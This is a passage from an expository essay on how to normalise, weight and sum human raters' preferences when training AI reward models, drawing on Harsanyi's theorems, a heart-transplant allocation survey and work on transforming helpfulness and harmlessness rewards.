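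The developer faces the same decision in training. If each pair of answers is scaled separately, every rater contributes 0 or 1, and the sum becomes a majority vote. Scaling each prompt separately preserves more information but can violate unanimity across prompts. Suppose half the prompts are about medicine and half about page layout, and Hana and Ivo disagree about both. On a medical prompt, Hana gains 1 if the model follows her preference, and Ivo gains 0.1 if it follows his. On a layout prompt, the gains are 0.1 for Hana and 1 for Ivo.

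Separate scaling turns all of these gains into 1, so every policy gets the same reward. But a policy that follows Hana on medicine and Ivo on layout gives each of them an average gain of 0.5, while a policy that does the opposite gives each of them 0.05, so both raters prefer the first. This argument compares each rater's gains only with that rater's own gains on other prompts, so it supports using one scale per rater for all prompts, however the developer compares one rater with another.

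### Looking for a common yardstick

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for an external change that can serve as a common unit of utility. Money can do this in simple economic models, where an extra dollar adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever else they have. They generalise the dollar to any type of change that meets two conditions. Everyone must prefer more of it to less, and adding the same amount of it to two options must never alter anyone's preference between them. They define a set of utility functions as comparable if one unit of some such change always adds 1 to everyone's utility.

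For raters who follow expected utility, such a change can be a shift of probability from one output to another. We divide each rater's utilities by the rater's gain from the whole shift. For Hana and Ivo, different shifts lead to different choices:

| Shift worth 1 to each rater | Hana's multiplier | Ivo's multiplier | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From D to B | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| From D to an even chance of A or C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |

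Both raters prefer both shifts, so either shift can serve as the unit. Using the shift from D to B gives Hana ten times Ivo's multiplier, because that shift is worth only 0.1 on her original scale. In general, the people who care least about the shift used as the unit get the most weight. Using the shift from D to an even chance of A or C gives the same result as equal range in this case.

Once a unit is chosen, Caradonna and Raines prove that anonymity, strong Pareto and two conditions on what information the ranking may use lead to a plain sum. They say the weights in Harsanyi's theorem are indeterminate because many shifts could serve as the unit. If everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, as people do about sums of money, using the shift from the worst to the best as the unit gives relative utilitarianism. Another type of shift moves a lottery away from the worst outcome in proportion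 to the lottery's distance from that outcome. Using it as the unit gives the logarithm of each person's expected utility above the worst outcome. Adding these logarithms ranks lotteries by the product of the expected utilities, which violates independence. When preferences are varied enough, every possible unit is one of these two types or a mix of them.

Caradonna and Raines leave the choice of unit to further economic or normative considerations, and they don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people actually feel. An example in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* shows that the choice can change which pricing is better for consumers. A seller charges students $20 and adults $35, and would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. Measured in money, the single price raises consumers' total benefit from $71,250 to $82,500. When utilities are scaled to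 an equal range, the single price lowers the students' utility from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33, so it is worse overall if there are as many students as adults.

Some pools have no common unit. If A and C were the only outputs, Hana and Ivo would never both welcome the same shift. A single pair of raters with exactly opposite preferences rules out a common unit for the whole pool, however large it is.

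The definition also implies that two people who rank all lotteries alike must have the same scale. In the earlier example, the careful and careless raters ranked every lottery the same way, but the careful raters' scores were six times as large. Any shift would have six times the value on the careful raters' scale, so the definition rules out equal choice noise for that pool. This seems right if the groups differ only in attention. But two people with identical preferences can have different amounts at stake, and the definition rules that out too.

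### Averaging people's values for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. Each result listed six objectives, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for disadvantaged patients and the distance hearts travel. The researchers had to choose a normalisation, and they scaled every objective from 0 to 1. On average, about 40 comparisons were enough to estimate how much weight a respondent gave to each objective.

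A respondent's comparisons determine only the ratios between the six weights. The study scales each respondent's weights to a Euclidean length of 1, so that their squares add up to 1, before averaging them across respondents. Zilberstein and colleagues note that averaging requires some common normalisation, and that one could instead make each respondent's weights add up to 1.

These options closely match equal range and equal variance. If each respondent's weights add up to 1, their utility runs from 0, when all six objectives are at their worst, to 1, when all are at their best. Euclidean scaling gives every respondent's utility the same variance if the objectives vary independently and by the same amount across the possible results.

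The two scalings can give very different results. Suppose one respondent cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six objectives. If each person's weights add up to 1, life years get 58 per cent of the combined weight. With Euclidean scaling, the balanced respondent has a weight of 0.41 on every objective, for a total of 2.45, while the other respondent's total is still 1. Life years then get 41 per cent of the combined weight.

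In the study, life years had the largest average weight (0.37), followed by waiting-list survival (0.28), and distance had the smallest (0.04). The researchers trained an allocation policy on the averaged weights and compared it with the current US policy in a simulation based on historical data. The new policy did better on five objectives and worse only on distance, so its advantage hardly depends on the normalisation.

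The normalisation matters more when comparing the new policy with one that always chooses the patient predicted to gain the most life years. That policy gained 10.21 life years per donor, slightly more than the new policy's 10.10. But it gave transplants to 60.8 per cent of socio-economically disadvantaged patients, compared with 66.2 per cent under the new policy. Respondents who care mostly about life years could reasonably prefer the policy that gains more of them, and their influence on the average depends on how the researchers scale each respondent's weights.

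### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, which he first published in 1953. His impartial observer theorem imagines someone who ranks outcomes without knowing who they will be. The observer has an equal chance of becoming each of the $n$ people, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. If the observer follows expected utility, the value of outcome $x$ is

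$$V(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(x,i),$$

where $v(x,i)$ is the value that the observer places on being person $i$ in outcome $x$. Harsanyi also assumes that when the observer imagines being Hana for certain, they rank lotteries as Hana does. It follows that $v(x,i) = c_i\,u_i(x) + d_i$, with $c_i$ positive. Equal chances therefore become equal weights.

The main objection is that the equal weights apply to the observer's numbers $v$, not to the utilities measured for each person. The weight on $u_i$ is $c_i/n$, and $c_i$ comes from the observer's judgment of how much is at stake in being person $i$. Suppose one observer thinks that getting A instead of D matters as much to Hana as getting B instead of D matters to Ivo. This observer values A at 0.50 and B at 0.55, and so chooses B. Another thinks that Hana's gain is twice as large as Ivo's, values A at 1.0 and B at 0.6, and so chooses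 A. Both observers are impartial and satisfy all the premises.

Harsanyi replied that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same once we allow for differences in taste and upbringing, so informed observers should reach similar comparisons. His argument is plausible when the stakes are obvious, as with a wrong dose, but it helps less with Hana's taste for short answers. An observer could know exactly what caused her taste and still be unable to tell how much satisfying it is worth compared with satisfying Ivo's. The dispute about whether risk utility measures well-being also applies to the observer's numbers.

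Even so, the thought experiment makes clear that the interests of everyone the model affects count, including users who never rate anything and people discussed in its answers, because the observer could become any of them. It supports equal weights for all these people, but supports equal weights for raters only if the raters represent them.

### Weights set by recruitment and label counts

Pooled training counts comparisons rather than people. Suppose 20 full-time raters supply 900 comparisons each and 20 occasional raters supply 100 each. The full-time raters then have nine tenths of the influence on the loss, before any of the discounting of firm preferences that comes with the fit. If the dataset records who made each choice, the developer can correct for this by minimising

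$$-\sum_i \frac{a_i}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log\sigma\big(r(y^+_{ij})-r(y^-_{ij})\big),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of comparisons from rater $i$ and $a_i$ is the weight the developer intends that rater to have. In the standard format, records omit the rater's identity, so nobody can make this correction afterwards.

Which raters judge which prompts also matters. If only French-speaking raters judge French prompts, their choices are the only direct evidence about the reward for those prompts, whatever weights the developer has set for the whole pool.

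Recruitment sets weights in the same way. Suppose two groups of users are equally large, but 80 of the 100 raters come from the first group and 20 from the second. The developer can multiply the weights of the first group's raters by 0.625 and those of the second group's by 2.5, so that each group has half of the total weight. This makes the estimate noisier, because the weighted pool is only about as informative as 64 equally weighted raters. Re-weighting also requires the developer to know which groups differ, and it cannot help a group with no raters.

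The heart-transplant study had 26 respondents from academic communities, so patients, donors' families and surgeons had a say only if they belonged to those communities and answered. Zilberstein and colleagues also removed people who quit early, after 8.3 questions on average. That was reasonable, since a few answers are not enough to estimate six weights, but it gave zero weight to anyone without the patience for a long survey.

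### Choosing unequal weights on purpose

Developers may have good reasons to weight raters unequally. Expertise justifies extra weight for a rater's factual judgments but not for their preferences. If a doctor's single score reflects both a prediction about readers and a liking for formal prose, any extra weight applies to both.

Whether the people most affected by an answer should get extra weight depends on whether the scale already reflects their larger stakes. Suppose nine readers each gain 0.1 from an answer and a tenth loses 1, on a scale that makes gains and losses comparable between readers. The total is −0.1, so the answer loses under equal weights, and the tenth reader needs no extra weight. Now suppose the developer rescales each reader's scores to the same range over two options, this answer and a refusal. The nine gains and the one loss all become 1, and the answer wins by 9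 to 1. Giving the tenth reader a weight of 10 restores the difference in stakes that the rescaling removed, and the answer loses by 10 to 9. On the original scale, the same weight would count the tenth reader's larger stake twice.

A developer may want to weight people unequally for reasons that don't depend on the size of anyone's gain, such as giving priority to people who are badly off or letting patients have the final say about advice on their own treatment. These weights are compatible with anonymity in a broad sense if anyone in the same position would receive them. But justifying them requires a moral view about priority or authority, which Harsanyi's theorem does not supply.

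### Incentives to exaggerate

If raters report numbers and the developer adds them up, anyone can gain influence by multiplying their numbers by ten. Equal range prevents this, but raters can still misreport the values between the ends of the scale. If Ana and Ben report honestly, B beats A. If Ana reports 0.3 for B instead of 0.9, A wins by 1.4 to 1.3. Ben can respond by reporting 0 for A instead of 0.4, which puts B ahead again. If both keep doing this, each ends up reporting 1 for a favourite and 0 for everything else, and the reports no longer show that Ana likes B almost as much as A.

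Equal variance creates a different incentive, which is to pretend to care about only one answer. Ivo values B and C equally, and with honest reports A beats B by 2.38 to 2.24. If he claims to like only B, his standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.43, so his rating of B counts for more, and B wins by 2.55 to 2.38.

No method of adding scores can remove the problem entirely. In 1973 Allan Gibbard proved that under any rule that doesn't use chance and has three or more possible outcomes, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting, unless one person dictates the result. Letting a randomly selected rater decide removes the incentive to misreport, but it ignores how strongly raters feel.

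Pairwise comparisons leave less room for exaggeration because a rater can report only which answer is better. Methods that infer strength of preference from other signals give raters new ways to exaggerate. The response-time estimate, for instance, gives fast choices the most weight, so a rater who knew this could gain influence by clicking quickly. Hired raters may have little reason to do so because the result usually doesn't affect them. Users who rate the model they rely on, or organisations with a stake in its answers, have a stronger motive.

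### Adding up objectives instead of people

Many developers fit separate reward models for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness and then add the scores. The formula looks like Harsanyi's, with objectives in place of people, and it has the same ambiguity of scale. Suppose raters pick the more harmless of two typical answers 95 per cent of the time and the more helpful one 73 per cent of the time. The fitted scores then differ by about 2.9 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness. Because raters agree more often about harmlessness, a plain sum gives it nearly three times as much influence, even though the developer has not decided that it matters three times as much.

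The arguments for equal weights do not apply to objectives, because an objective has no claim to equal treatment and an impartial observer cannot imagine being one. The number of objectives is also arbitrary. If a developer splits harmlessness into toxicity, privacy and dangerous advice, and gives each the weight that harmlessness had, the total influence of harmlessness may triple.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to plain sums. A high score on one objective can hide a very low score on another. In their example, a prisoner asks about ways to escape from jail, and a dangerous reply gets the same total as a much safer one. They also object that a plain sum rewards improvement on an objective that is already satisfactory as much as improvement on one that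 is not.

They transform the scores before adding them. With the settings they chose for harmlessness, a score $r$ becomes

$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+r) & \text{if } r > 0,\\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −1.5 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 0.4. The plain sum ranks the more harmful answer higher, by 1.5 to 1.4. After the transformation, the more harmful answer totals 0 and the safer one about 1.34.

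Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, by transforming the harmlessness reward and leaving the helpfulness reward unchanged. They compared the resulting model with a baseline trained on an unweighted sum of the rewards, using a larger Gemma model as the judge. Leaving out ties, the model trained with the transformation won 75 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness and 52 per cent for helpfulness. But the transformation doubles the penalty for harmful answers, so a plain sum with a larger weight on harmlessness might have produced some of the same improvement. When the researchers removed only the logarithm, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the heavier penalty.

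If we treat the two original scores as the utilities of two individuals, the transformed reward violates strong Pareto. Suppose helpfulness is the same in every case, and compare a certain harmlessness score of 1 with an even chance of 3.2 or −1. The gamble has the higher expected harmlessness, 1.1, but its transformed value is −0.28, compared with 0.69 for the certain score.

This is a problem only if the original harmlessness score is a good measure of how much is at stake, and a Bradley–Terry fit does not ensure that it is. The developer can say that the transformed score is the right scale for risks of harm and that the final reward is a plain sum on that scale. Harsanyi's theorem neither supports nor contradicts this position, because it takes each risk utility as given, and an objective has no preferences over lotteries from which to measure its risk utility.

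People do have such preferences, so a developer can ask them how to trade the objectives off. If respondent $i$ gives objective $k$ a weight of $w_{ik}$, and an output scores $x_k$ on that objective, the average utility of the $n$ respondents is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} w_{ik}\,x_k = \sum_k \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{ik}\Big)x_k.$$

The sum over objectives is then also a sum over people, with each objective's weight equal to the average of the respondents' weights for it. Zilberstein and colleagues used this method to get a weight of 0.37 for life years. The developer doesn't choose the weights on objectives directly, but still has to choose whom to ask and how to put their answers on a common scale.
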